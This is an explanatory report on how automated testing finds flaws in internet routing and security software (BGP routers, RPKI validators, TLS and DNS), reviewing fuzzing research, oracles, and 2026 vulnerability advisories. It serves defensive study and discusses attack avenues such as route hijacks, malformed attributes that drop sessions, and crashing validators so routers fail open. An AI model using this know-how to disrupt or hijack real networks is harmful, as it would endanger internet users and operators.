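# Which internet protocols and routing systems are most exposed to automated search for flaws: BGP, DNS and TLS

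## What do BGP, DNS and TLS do, and how does a program search them for flaws?

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), the Domain Name System (DNS) and Transport Layer Security (TLS) are sets of rules for exchanging messages over the internet. BGP determines the routes that traffic takes between networks. DNS translates names into numerical addresses. TLS encrypts a connection and lets a browser check the identity of the server it has reached. Nearly everything online depends on all three. Software that implements them must read messages from machines its owner does not control, and a mistake in the code that reads those messages can give an attacker a way in.

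Researchers look for such mistakes partly by reading code and partly by automated search, in which one program generates inputs for another and monitors how it responds. The oldest method, fuzzing, dates from the early 1990s, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed random data to Unix tools to test their reliability. Later methods borrowed ideas from evolution and machine learning, and in the 2020s researchers began using language models as well.

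### One visit to a website

When someone types the name of a newspaper's website into a browser, the browser sends the name to a DNS resolver, a server that looks up addresses for users. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for the name's ending, such as .org. Those servers refer it to the newspaper's own name servers, which return the address. The resolver sends the address to the browser and stores it for a while.

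Those answers all come from machines that other people run. Anyone can register a domain for a few dollars and run its name servers, and any resolver that looks up a name in that domain will read whatever those servers send back. The resolver's operator cannot avoid this by refusing to query strangers' servers, because a resolver has to look up names in other people's domains.

Plain DNS also has no way to prove who wrote an answer. If a forged reply matches the question and arrives before the real one, the resolver may store it and serve it to everyone who asks. DNSSEC addresses this with digital signatures. The owner of a domain signs its records, the level above vouches for the owner's key, and so on up to the root. A resolver that checks the signatures can reject a forgery, but most domain owners still do not sign their records. Checking also has a drawback, because the resolver must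 process keys and signatures, which are complicated and come from the same untrusted sources as the answers.

Once the browser has an address, it sends its first packets, and BGP determines where they go. BGP distributes and computes paths between the tens of thousands of autonomous networks that make up the internet, according to *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (Sriram and Montgomery, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Routers at the edges of neighbouring networks keep a session open with each other, and each announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, along with the list of networks on the way there. The neighbour picks the routes it prefers and announces them onward. A router exchanges routes only with neighbours that its operator has set up by hand, but many of those routes originated several networks away, with people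 the operator has never heard of.

When two announcements cover the same address, the router follows the one for the smaller, more specific block. *BGPFuzz* (Zhang, Pasdar and Pham, 2025) treats default trust in neighbours as BGP's core vulnerability, because the protocol has no built-in check of who owns a block, whether a neighbour is genuine, or whether the listed path is real. A network that announces part of somebody else's addresses can therefore pull in their traffic, which operators call a hijack, whether it does so out of malice or because an engineer mistyped a line.

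The main repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Programs called validators download these records from servers around the world, check the signatures and pass the results to routers, which can then drop announcements that contradict a record. A separate NIST guide describes this as mitigating some misconfigurations and hijacks. The protection is partial because a record covers only the network at the origin of a route, so someone who puts the rightful network's number at the end of an invented path passes the check. Sriram and Montgomery discuss this as the forged-origin hijack, and they still class schemes that would check the whole path as emerging or future technology. Validators also have to process data from strangers, since an address holder may run its own publication server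 and validators everywhere will fetch from it.

Once packets reach the newspaper's server, TLS begins. The server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browser makers have agreed to trust) ties the site's name to a public key. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, the two sides derive shared secrets, and everything they send after that is encrypted. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, gives the aim as preventing eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. The server must always prove its identity, but the client does so only if the server asks.

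Neither side of a TLS connection can know who the other is until they have exchanged messages. A server's TLS library reads the opening message from anyone who can connect. A browser has to parse a certificate before it can tell whether the certificate is valid, so its parsing code handles unverified input.

The three protocols partly protect against one another's failures. A hijacker who diverts the newspaper's traffic still lacks a certificate in its name, so the browser should refuse the connection. But certificate authorities usually check whether an applicant controls a name through a DNS lookup and a connection over ordinary routes, so a good enough hijack or DNS forgery can fool the authority too.

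### Four kinds of weakness

These systems fail in several ways, and an automated search can reach some much more easily than others.

- An implementation flaw is a mistake in one program's code. The standard example is Heartbleed, a missing bounds check in the OpenSSL library that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory.
- A logic flaw is an implementation flaw that gives a wrong result without any crash, as when a validator accepts a record whose signature does not match.
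- A specification flaw is a weakness in the standard itself, which every program that follows the standard shares. BGP's missing check on who may announce a block is one.
- An operational attack needs no software flaw at all. A thief who steals the newspaper's password at the company where it registered its name can simply point the name at another server.

The reach of a flaw in one program depends on how many people run it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Heartbleed affected about 2 million web servers. Patching one library fixes an implementation flaw like this, but not a flaw in a protocol's specification. Zhang and colleagues compare changing BGP to replacing version 4 of the Internet Protocol, because routers all over the world would need the update.

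Configuration mistakes fit the scheme awkwardly because they require neither an attacker nor a bug. Zhang and colleagues cite industry reports that attribute more than 60% of network incidents to them. Their tool searches router configurations for problems, which shows that a search need not examine code. Sending generated input to a DNS server, however, will not reveal that someone chose a weak account password.

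### The search loop

Nearly every automated search method repeats four steps. It generates an input, runs the target on it, observes something about the run, and selects which inputs to build on next. The methods differ in how much they observe and how they use those observations.

Random fuzzing skips the last step. It generates inputs, records any crashes and discards the rest. Coverage-guided fuzzing also keeps some inputs that don't crash the target, which takes little extra computation. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes how AFL, the best-known tool of this type, does this. AFL starts with a queue of sample inputs. It picks one, decides how many variants to make, and makes them by flipping bits, doing simple arithmetic on values, or deleting and inserting blocks. Markers at every branch point in the target record which jumps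 each run takes. AFL saves variants that crash the target as results, adds those that show new behaviour to the queue, and discards the rest. A variant shows new behaviour if it takes a new jump, or takes a known one markedly more often than any earlier input did (twice rather than once, for example, but not 102 times rather than 101).

A small example shows how much this memory helps. Suppose a program reads three bytes and checks them in order, stopping at the first wrong one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256³, or 16,777,216, combinations, and blind random guessing needs about 16.8 million tries on average. If the searcher can see each time the program gets one check further, and keeps the input that got it there, it can find one byte at a time. That takes about 256 random guesses per byte, or 768 in total. If it never repeats a guess, the average falls to about 385.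 If its guesses can repeat and it must also guess which of the three positions to change, the average rises to 3 × 768, or roughly 2,300, which is still about 7,000 times fewer than blind guessing needs.

Böhme and colleagues work through a four-letter version, in which blind guessing takes about 4 billion tries and a guided search needs about 4,000. AFL at the time would have needed about 256,000, because in their example it generates a fixed 64,000 variants of each input it keeps, when about 1,000 would be enough. The waste is worse on real programs, where most variants follow the same few paths through the code. After ten minutes of fuzzing one Unix tool, 30% of the paths had been exercised by only one input each, while 10% had each been exercised by between 1,000 and 100,000. The modified fuzzer generates few variants of an input at first, generates more each time that input's turn comes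 round, and favours rarely exercised paths. On a set of standard Unix tools, it found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed in eight runs of 24 hours.

The toy example is easier to search than some real programs because it checks the bytes one after another, so the searcher can tell when a guess is partly right. If the program compared all three bytes in a single step, the searcher would get no such feedback and would again need 16.8 million tries. Digital signature checks work this way by design, and a nearly correct signature fails exactly as a random one does. Much of DNSSEC, RPKI and TLS can be reached only by passing checks of this type.

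Evolutionary search uses the same loop with a richer selection step. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them, alters and combines the better ones, and repeats over many generations. It overlaps with coverage-guided fuzzing. According to *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, AFL alters inputs and also joins the first half of one to the second half of another, which makes it a simple evolutionary search that scores inputs by whether they reach new code. People usually reserve the term "evolutionary search" for searches with a more deliberate score, such as how long the target took to answer.

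Reinforcement learning changes how the searcher generates inputs. The searcher treats each choice (which alteration to make, which message to send next) as an action, receives a reward when something interesting follows, and gradually favours the actions that earned rewards. This suits protocols such as BGP and TLS, in which a program's reaction to a message depends on the messages before it. For such protocols, Zhang and colleagues list reinforcement learning as one of several ways to use feedback from a running system, alongside simpler ones such as tracking the codes in its replies.

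How test inputs reach the code can matter as much as the choice of search method. *Fuzzing*, a page in the documentation of the open-source routing software FRRouting, reports mediocre results from fuzzing over a real network and very fruitful ones from feeding inputs straight to the code that processes packets.

### Knowing a fault when it appears

The search program still needs a rule, which testers call an oracle, for deciding that something has gone wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay by a researcher who tests compilers, says that producing random inputs is trivial, but producing meaningful ones and knowing whether the output is right are harder.

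Some faults are easy to detect. When a program crashes, the operating system reports it, so the search needs no understanding of BGP or TLS. There is no such signal when a resolver accepts a forged DNS answer. The resolver stores the answer and passes it to its users, and from outside the run looks like thousands of normal ones. A search finds only the faults that its oracle, the check for whether something went wrong, can recognise. This limit affects which flaws have been found in all three systems.

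The crash oracle is the most common. Testers strengthen it with sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler inserts so that a silent memory error stops the program immediately. A crash oracle doesn't require a description of what the target should do, but without one it can't detect logic flaws.

A delay oracle flags any input that takes the target too long to process, or that uses far more memory or computation than it should. This matters for servers, where an attacker may only want to keep the machine busy. The tester has to choose the threshold, and a slow answer is sometimes legitimate.

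Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike and flags any disagreement. It suits internet protocols well because each has several implementations written by independent teams. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) reasons that if two implementations of one specification differ, at least one is wrong. That holds only where the specification requires a single answer, and internet standards leave many choices to the implementer. According to *SmartOracle* (2026), most of the disagreements flagged in a typical run are not actionable bugs, and sorting through them by hand is the main limit on larger campaigns. Differential testing also misses mistakes that the programs share, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Database Management System Fuzzing* (2023) notes for databases. It therefore cannot detect a flaw in the specification itself, since every program that follows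 the standard will agree.

The last of the main oracles is a rule that the target must never violate. Sometimes the rule describes the output, and sometimes it relates several runs to each other, which testers call a metamorphic relation. For example, one test for a compression library computes a checksum over some data in a single pass and again piece by piece, and reports a fault if the two differ, so nobody needs to know the correct checksum in advance. Such rules can catch logic flaws, but somebody who knows the particular software has to think of them.

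In practice, few fuzzing tests check whether software behaves correctly. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, read the source code of 1,068 test drivers, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test, from Google's public fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz. They found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone to reveal flaws. About half of the rest checked only that the test input or the driver itself was in order, and 18.9% of all the drivers checked whether the library did its job correctly. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) similarly found that two of twelve adaptive testing systems had failure checks designed for security. The others would notice an authentication bypass only if it caused a visible failure.

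These figures cover open-source software in general, and the drivers for TLS or DNS software may be better than average. They still give reason to doubt that a heavily fuzzed program is safe. Years of fuzzing with a crash oracle provide good evidence about crashes but very little about whether a program accepts forged records.

### Why each further discovery costs more

Even for crashes, the search gets harder as it goes on. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this with two standard coverage-guided fuzzers on nearly three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. In one benchmark, 512 machines cut the time to find a set of known vulnerabilities from five hours and forty minutes to under a minute. But each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines.

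The explanation is probabilistic. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single random input triggers flaw number i. After n inputs, the chance that the search has missed this flaw is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of flaws found is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the flaws. Suppose each flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before, so one input in a thousand triggers the first, one in two thousand the second, and so on. After n inputs, the search has probably found the flaws whose chance is well above 1 in n and missed those whose chance is well below it. Doubling n therefore finds about one more flaw, and finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many inputs. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first cards are easy to get and the last ones are very hard.

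In their thought experiment, a company has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It moves to 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. On this reasoning, a defender who searches first and on a large scale leaves very few bugs within reach of an attacker using the same fuzzer.

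Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the timings of ordinary fuzzer runs. They assumed that machines share every discovery instantly, so their estimates of the machines needed are too low, if anything. The pattern also depends on some flaws being much easier to find than others, and it fails if all are equally likely to turn up or if only one is left. One program, an XML library, departed from the expected line for a stretch and then followed a second one. The most important limit is that the law describes a fixed fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, Cornelius Aschermann, who builds fuzzers, replied that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed, and that better mutation and feedback can cut the computing effort by orders of magnitude. An attacker with a different searcher or oracle is therefore near the start of a new curve, even if the defender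 has reached the far end of the old one.

In continuous fuzzing, where a service tests each project again day after day, the same early rush of bugs is followed by a low, steady rate of discovery that the theory leaves out. One such service, OSS-Fuzz, covered 1,320 open-source projects in August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million of its sessions from 878 projects. They found bugs in 36% of projects in the first session after joining and in 20% in the second. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5%. It then stayed around a median of 2.19% for the more than two thousand further sessions they could follow.

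Fuzzing keeps finding bugs because the software keeps changing. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) cites earlier work by Xiaogang Zhu and Marcel Böhme, who found that after the initial burst, about 77% of new bugs came from recent code changes. Fuzzing may also fail to keep up with those changes, so a library can be fuzzed continuously for years and still contain a growing amount of code that no fuzzer has run. Shirai and colleagues give the example of the TLS library Mbed TLS, whose code grew steadily over 2,247 coverage reports while the number of lines the fuzzer executed hardly changed, so the tested share shrank.

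### What exposure means

From here on, a system's exposure to automated search means who can send it input, how easily a search finds flaws in it, and how much damage a flaw would do.

The systems above differ a good deal in who can send them data. Anyone who can connect to a web server can send data to its TLS library. Anyone with a cheap domain can get a DNS resolver to read its records. A router accepts BGP sessions only from neighbours its operator has configured, although those neighbours relay some data from distant networks. Validators fetch data from any address holder who runs a publication server.

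How easily a search finds flaws depends as much on the oracle, the test that detects a flaw, as on the code. Crashes in a parser are easy to detect, but wrong decisions about trust are much harder to detect unless there are other programs to compare or a written rule to check against. A program that has already been through thousands of search sessions also has fewer easily found flaws left, at least of the type those sessions could detect.

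A flaw's impact depends on how much damage it does and how far that damage spreads. A crash in one DNS resolver cuts off its users until it restarts, while a check that accepts forged certificates undermines every connection that relies on it, possibly for years before anyone notices.

A program with a long list of published flaws may be badly written, or many people may have searched it with good tools and its developers may have fixed what they found. A program with no published flaws may simply be untested. Counts of published flaws are therefore weak evidence about the second part of exposure unless we also know how hard people looked and with what oracle.

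## What has automated testing found in routers?

In 2003, the Cisco engineers Convery and Franz presented *BGP Vulnerability Testing*, a study that fuzzed BGP software, at the Black Hat security conference. They wanted to check claims that outsiders could easily break BGP, which they considered largely speculative claims. They tested seven BGP implementations from unnamed vendors with 1,200 malformed messages. Some messages were random data, and others were valid up to a point and then contained errors, because a program that handles errors deep inside a message probably handles most errors. The tests exposed four flaws, each in a different implementation, and three of them required an attacker who was already a configured neighbour or used a valid network number.

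Convery and Franz concluded that the most damaging attacks come from someone deliberately misconfiguring a trusted router, not from bugs. They said they had tested route announcements less thoroughly than the messages that open a session. They left the spread of malformed announcements from router to router for later work, and that spread turned out to matter a good deal.

### Forescout's return to the question

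Twenty years later, dos Santos, Guiot and colleagues at the security company Forescout found no comparable study since. In *Route to Bugs*, they counted 129 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) for BGP implementations and attributed 123 of them to message parsing. Juniper, Cisco and the related open-source programs Quagga and FRRouting accounted for 84% of the 123. Of the flaws, 82% allowed only denial of service. Nine might have let an attacker run code, though the team found no evidence that this would work in practice.

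In *Analyzing the Security of BGP Message Parsing*, Amri, Dashevskyi and colleagues tested seven BGP implementations, three open source (FRRouting, BIRD and OpenBGPD) and four closed (Cisco IOS, Juniper Junos OS, Arista EOS and MikroTik RouterOS). They first read the open code and some of MikroTik's compiled program, and found no flaws. They then wrote a fuzzer because they could not find an open-source one for BGP. It sends the target a malformed message and checks whether it has crashed. They limited each test case to five hours.

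The fuzzer found two closely related flaws in FRRouting almost immediately. The researchers found a third by hand, in code that the project had reused. All three were out-of-bounds reads, in which the program reads past the end of the data it received. An attacker could repeatedly crash the BGP process, which would lose its sessions and routes for several seconds each time until it restarted. FRRouting's developers fixed the flaws quickly, some on the day of the report. The fuzzer found no flaws in the other six implementations.

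The team had wondered whether a short list of past flaws points to good code or to a lack of attention. Their result leans a little towards good code, since BIRD, OpenBGPD, Arista and MikroTik all had short lists and all held up under testing, while FRRouting had a long one. The test was weak, though, because the fuzzer detected little besides crashes, and the researchers could observe most of the closed systems only from outside. They called the three flaws very low-hanging fruit, so the study mainly rules out other flaws that are as easy to find.

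FRRouting's flaws also travel further than its name does. Nvidia's Cumulus and the Microsoft-backed SONiC, two operating systems for network equipment, both include it.

### Who can reach a BGP router

BGP runs over TCP, the usual way to set up a connection between two machines, so a stranger can at least try to connect. Amri and colleagues counted more than 330,000 internet hosts with BGP enabled. Close to 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, replied to an unsolicited opening message.

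None of the seven implementations, in its default configuration, let an unknown peer establish a BGP session, and Convery and Franz had found the same in 2003. Cisco IOS rejected the TCP connection itself. The other six accepted it, waited for the opening message and then closed the connection, and Junos OS identified itself in the process.

FRRouting processed part of the opening message before checking who sent it. An attacker could therefore exploit two of the three flaws by forging a trusted neighbour's address, without taking over the neighbour. Forging an address across a whole TCP connection is hard from a distance, and operators can filter such traffic at the edge of their networks. A careless router configuration could remove these obstacles, and the Forescout team tested only default configurations.

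In 2003, Convery and Franz probed 115,466 routers and found that 4,602 accepted a connection on the BGP port, but 16,815 accepted one on at least one port for remote administration. The survey is too old to indicate current rates.

### How a bad announcement gets past the first neighbour

Distant networks can also harm a router, not only its direct neighbours. A route announcement carries attributes, which are extra information such as the list of networks on the path. Engineers keep inventing new attributes, and BGP's designers wanted these to work before every router understood them. A router that receives certain kinds of unfamiliar attribute therefore forwards them without interpreting them.

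If a network announces a route with a malformed attribute of this kind, routers that do not recognise the attribute forward the route until it reaches one that does and finds the error. The original standard required that router to close its session with the neighbour that had sent the message, even though the neighbour had done nothing wrong. Closing the session also removed all the valid routes learned from that neighbour. When the session came back, the neighbour sent the same route and the session closed again. APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023) traces the rule to the first BGP specification, published in 1989.

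Chen, Scudder and colleagues (2015), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, changed the standard. They pointed out that one bad announcement could multiply on its way and bring down many sessions far from its source. Their revision sets out four responses, from mildest to most severe:

- drop the attribute and keep the route, which is allowed only if the attribute has no effect on the choice of routes;
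- treat the routes in the message as withdrawn and keep everything else;
- ignore all further routes of that type on the session;
- close the session.

The second response now covers most cases. It can leave routers inside one network with inconsistent routes, which can make packets loop or get lost. Chen and colleagues accepted this risk because they judged it rarer and less harmful than lost sessions. The last response still applies to some errors, because a router cannot withdraw addresses if it cannot work out which ones a message refers to. *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) proposes a further revision to deal with these errors.

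In June 2023, eight years after the revision of BGP's error-handling rules, a malformed or half-supported attribute from a small Brazilian network caused Juniper routers to drop BGP sessions. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs a BGP monitoring business, then fuzzed several vendors' routers in a private laboratory. *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling* (benjojo, 2023) reports the results. He placed an ordinary router between the fuzzer and the target so that the tests counted only messages that another router would pass on. He treated a lost session, rather than a crash, as the sign of a flaw.

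Juniper, Nokia, Extreme Networks, FRRouting and OpenBGPD all failed the tests. According to APNIC, the tested MikroTik, Ubiquiti, Arista and Cisco systems showed no errors. FRRouting and OpenBGPD had both adopted the revised rules, but each still mishandled one attribute. OpenBGPD's fault was in a recently added feature.

Forescout had fuzzed Junos OS and OpenBGPD at about the same time and reported no flaws in either. Different inputs and versions may explain part of this, but the way failures were detected probably explains more. A crash detector does not flag a router that closes a session, as the old standard requires, because the router keeps running.

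The vendors' responses varied. OpenBSD's developers, who maintain OpenBGPD, produced a fix very quickly, and FRRouting's came after publication. Juniper issued an advisory and promised a software release, while Nokia told customers to turn on an existing setting. Extreme declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, arguing that it followed the older standard and that customers knew the risk. Cartwright-Cox ended up warning large networks directly. According to APNIC's article, no outside body tests BGP software exhaustively for conformance, so finding problems like this depends on people who have time to look for them.

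### Wrong routes without a crash

A router can also keep every session up and still choose the wrong route, or accept a route its operator meant to block. Fuzzing seldom finds such errors because they depend on a combination of an announcement, a configuration and the routes already in the router's memory. *MESSI* (Singha, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) instead generates these combinations from a model.

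Researchers wrote a small program that behaves as the BGP standard requires, then used symbolic execution, in which a solver finds an input for each possible path through the program. For example, BGP chooses between two routes by comparing one property at a time, moving to the next if there is a tie. The first route might win on the first comparison, or the two might tie and the second win on path length, and the solver produces a pair of routes for each case. The whole decision rule needed 18 tests. The researchers ran each test on real BGP software and compared its routing table with the small program's output.

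A single model of BGP would have far too many paths, so Singha and colleagues built separate models for route selection, filtering, the merging of neighbouring address blocks, and changes over time. If filtering has 1,000 paths and route selection has 18, one combined model has up to 1,000 × 18 = 18,000 paths, while two separate models have 1,000 + 18 = 1,018. Separate models miss faults that appear only when features interact.

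About 150,000 tests produced failures in 210 groups. The researchers examined one failure from each group by hand, because a disagreement could also be a legitimate choice by the software's developers or an error in the model. They found 22 bugs, 18 of them previously unknown. Developers acknowledged 11 and had fixed 8. Of the 22 bugs, 17 involved filtering.

One FRRouting bug of this type appears when an operator replaces a filter that accepts everything with a narrower one. The router fails to clear a stored shortcut, so it keeps accepting routes that the new filter should reject. It doesn't crash, and the displayed configuration is correct. The bug matters for security because filters are among the main defences against hijacks, but a distant attacker does not write the victim's filters and would have to be lucky or well informed to exploit it.

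The total of 22 somewhat overstates the number of distinct bugs. All five bugs in Quagga also appear in the list for FRRouting, which began as a copy of Quagga's code, and the developers attributed one of the FRRouting items to a documentation error. The tests found no bugs in BIRD, but many did not apply to it because it supports few of the pattern-matching features where other implementations had bugs. The only closed-source target was Fastplane, a simulator, so the tests did not cover routers from Cisco, Juniper or any other commercial vendor. MESSI also does not look for memory errors or slow responses, so it hardly overlaps with Forescout's fuzzer.

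### Configurations and interior protocols

BGPFuzz, a configuration tester built by Zhang and colleagues, runs Cisco router software in a virtual network, alters one router's settings according to the grammar of the configuration language, and checks for dropped sessions, unreachable addresses and diverted traffic. The team tested it on three problems they already knew about. It reproduced two of them, a session that closed when a neighbour sent more routes than a configured limit and a hijack by a more specific address block. A random fuzzer found only the third, an invalid configuration, which BGPFuzz is designed not to generate.

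This is more a demonstration than a finding. The runs lasted ten minutes, and the tool includes a routine that takes an existing block and announces a smaller piece of it, so it was almost designed to produce the hijack. The virtual networks had 5 to 15 routers because larger ones exceeded the available hardware. Zhang and colleagues argue that most anomalies show up locally, which seems plausible for dropped sessions but less so for routes that leak across several networks. BGPFuzz does run closed-source router software, but it was not used to look for flaws in that software.

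Routers inside a single organisation find paths with other protocols, which get less attention. In *Automatically Fuzzing Routing Protocols* (2026), Vivian and Bonaventure asked whether a fuzzer could test such a protocol without a description of it. Their first tool analyses 120 recorded packets per protocol and infers where each message stores its lengths and checksums. The second alters the contents, then corrects the lengths and checksums so that the router does not immediately reject the message. They tried the tools on the FRRouting implementations of IS-IS, EIGRP and Babel.

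In work presented in May 2026, Vivian and Bonaventure found three flaws in EIGRP and one in IS-IS. One EIGRP flaw caused an endless loop that used up the processor and locked the operator out of the router's command line. Another made the program read memory it should not touch, and the third made internal checks fail, which aborted the process. The IS-IS flaw made the process crash, restart, crash again within seconds and then stay down. By the time of the presentation, the developers had fixed the endless loop and the memory read.

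The inference apparently contributed little to the EIGRP result, since a purely random fuzzer also crashed the code after 15 to 20 inputs. It helped more with Babel, where after 2,000 packets it had reached 81% of the relevant code, against 74% for random fuzzing, but it found no flaw. The simplest explanation for the EIGRP result is that few people had ever fuzzed that code. An outsider would normally have no way to send it messages, because routers use these protocols only with others inside the same organisation.

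Vivian and Bonaventure left BGP for future work because their tools handle separate packets and BGP sends a continuous stream. They also did not test any commercial routers, although the lab software they used supports some.

### The advisories of 2026

More flaws in FRRouting were disclosed in 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-37457* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in FRRouting's handling of FlowSpec, a BGP feature for distributing traffic filters. GCVE's *CVE-2026-37459* (2026) describes an integer underflow, a subtraction that wraps round to a huge number, in versions 10.0 to 10.6. In *CVE-2026-37460*, Red Hat rated a missing input check as Important because a remote attacker could use it to disrupt the service without logging in. All three flaws allow denial of service through BGP messages, much like those Forescout counted. Vulners' *CVE-2026-5107* describes an access control fault.

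The most telling example came in November. OffSeq's *In FRRouting 8.4 and later, bgpd frees the same memory twice* (2026) reports that this can happen when certain neighbours disconnect. Forescout fuzzed version 8.4, and the flaw apparently remained for four years. It depends on how the operator has configured neighbours, so a fuzzer that works from one default configuration would not trigger it.

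Closed-source routers had flaws too. In October, FastNetMon relayed a Juniper advisory about a buffer overflow in FlowSpec handling, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity (*Critical Juniper Junos OS Vulnerabilities Affecting BGP FlowSpec and IKE*, 2026). FRRouting's out-of-bounds write was also in FlowSpec.

The entry for another FRRouting flaw, releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-37458*, links to advisories by a researcher named Mert Satilmaz. Catalogue entries give the class of flaw and the affected versions but rarely the method of discovery, so it is hard to tell from them whether a fuzzer, a language model or a person reading the code found a given bug.

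For commercial routers, the more revealing work in 2026 examined their internals. *Hacking the internet core routers from Juniper and Cisco* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by Pierre Emeriaud at the TROOPERS security conference. He argued that these routers look hard to break only from outside, and that inside they are virtualised Linux or Unix servers with serious weaknesses in design and implementation. MikroTik's RouterOS, which had come through both Forescout's and Cartwright-Cox's BGP tests, fared badly in September. Researchers working with AI needed only days to find a chain of flaws that bypasses the login and gives an attacker administrator access, according to *AI Helps Uncover MikroTrick Attack Chain in MikroTik RouterOS* (Paganini, 2026).

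## What has automated testing found in the software that checks routes?

Validators, the programs that check routes for routers, take data from far more people than routers do. A validator starts from the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses, follows the links in their records to every other repository, and downloads whatever it finds. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) counts about 100 repositories and more than 400,000 records. An operator cannot sensibly leave out a repository that looks doubtful, because that would discard the records of every address holder who publishes there.

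Any address holder may run a repository. Dirksen's *Who's Running All Those Tiny RPKI Servers?* found that cloud companies, internet providers, schools and hobbyists were running the smaller ones in April 2026. One repository covered address blocks dense with mailing domains, which Dirksen took as a strong sign of a spam operation. Dirksen suggested that its owner might want a separate repository because it adds a step for anyone trying to shut the operation down.

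In *Exploring the Landscape of RPKI Relying Parties*, Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner (2025) set up their own repository to measure how many validators a newcomer can reach. On 1 July 2025, validators at 5,775 addresses in 3,597 networks and 126 countries fetched from it, compared with 2,587 addresses in the same test three years earlier. Anyone who put a malicious record in such a repository would deliver it to all of these machines without finding or contacting them.

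Digital signatures do little to prevent this because they only identify the publisher. A malicious publisher holds a genuine key for its own addresses and can sign any record with it, however strange the contents.

### How much routing depends on validators

According to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), the share of announced address blocks that agree with a signed record rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% in September 2026. Much of the increase came from China, where the share of older-style (IPv4) addresses that agree with a signed record rose from 3.7% to 83.0%.

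Far fewer networks act on the records. *Batch Me If You Can* (Schulmann and Vogel, 2026) reports that 30.1% enforced the checks in April 2026. Even so, their filtering sharply limits the spread of routes that contradict the records. Among the routers that feed two public monitoring projects, IPinfo found that a typical valid route reached 596, while a typical route that contradicted a record reached two. Large carriers probably do much of this filtering, so smaller networks benefit from validators they do not run.

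Three programs do nearly all the validating. In the July 2025 measurement, Routinator accounted for 67.6% of installations, rpki-client for 25.9% and Fort for 3.2%. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a different measurement that gives 72%, 21% and 5%. By either measurement, a serious flaw in Routinator would affect about two thirds of all validators.

### When a validator stops

A router classes each announced route as matching a record, contradicting one, or not covered by any. Routers normally accept routes that no record covers, because about three in ten announced address blocks still lack a valid record and a network that dropped them all would lose contact with a large part of the internet. A router with no validation data therefore "fails open", meaning that it treats every route as unrecorded and accepts it, including hijacks it would have dropped if it had the data.

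The change is not immediate, because routers keep the last data they received for a while. *The CURE to Vulnerabilities in RPKI Validation* (Mirdita, Schulmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the default periods as six minutes for Cisco, an hour for Juniper and two hours for FRRouting. Restarting the crashed validator in time prevents the change.

Traffic keeps flowing after the data expires, so crashing a validator gains an attacker little by itself. The attacker must also announce the victim's addresses while the check is off and get the announcement past other networks whose validators still work. But if the flaw is in a widely used program, many other networks' validators may be down too.

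A validator outage would harm a few networks more directly. In July 2026 the operator Stefan-Gabriel Lungu asked a mailing list for European network operators to recommend a reliable public validator. Ben (2026), in *Public RPKI RTR Validators*, replied that losing every validator should not matter much to a network, since routes without a record should pass. Lungu answered that routes from downstream customers were dropped if they had no record. On such a network, an outage could cut customers off. Doering (2026) saw this as a reason for networks to run their own validators, and described one that runs Routinator and rpki-client side by side.

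Running two different validators is a good defence, because a flaw in one seldom exists in the other. Yet only 14.2% of the networks in the July 2025 measurement ran more than one. Several of the biggest carriers did, but some of them included a discontinued or outdated program.

### Why ordinary fuzzers got nowhere

Until 2023 no one had tested validators systematically. *RPKI* (2024), a review of the system's readiness for general use, found that most known RPKI vulnerabilities were in validators and that their developers lacked tools to look for more. The developers relied on manual testing and small tests of single functions.

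Almost any change an ordinary fuzzer makes to a signed record breaks the signature, so the validator rejects the record before running the code more worth testing. The tester can avoid this by holding the signing key, as a malicious publisher would, and re-signing the record after each change.

The links between records are harder to deal with. A validator accepts a record only if it is consistent with a certificate, a list of revoked certificates and a manifest (a signed list of everything the publisher has issued), and these must also be consistent with each other. By Schulmann and Vogel's count, a record naming the network that may announce a block of addresses has at least 51 values, and at least 16 of them depend on other values in the same record or elsewhere. Changing one record therefore means recalculating parts of several.

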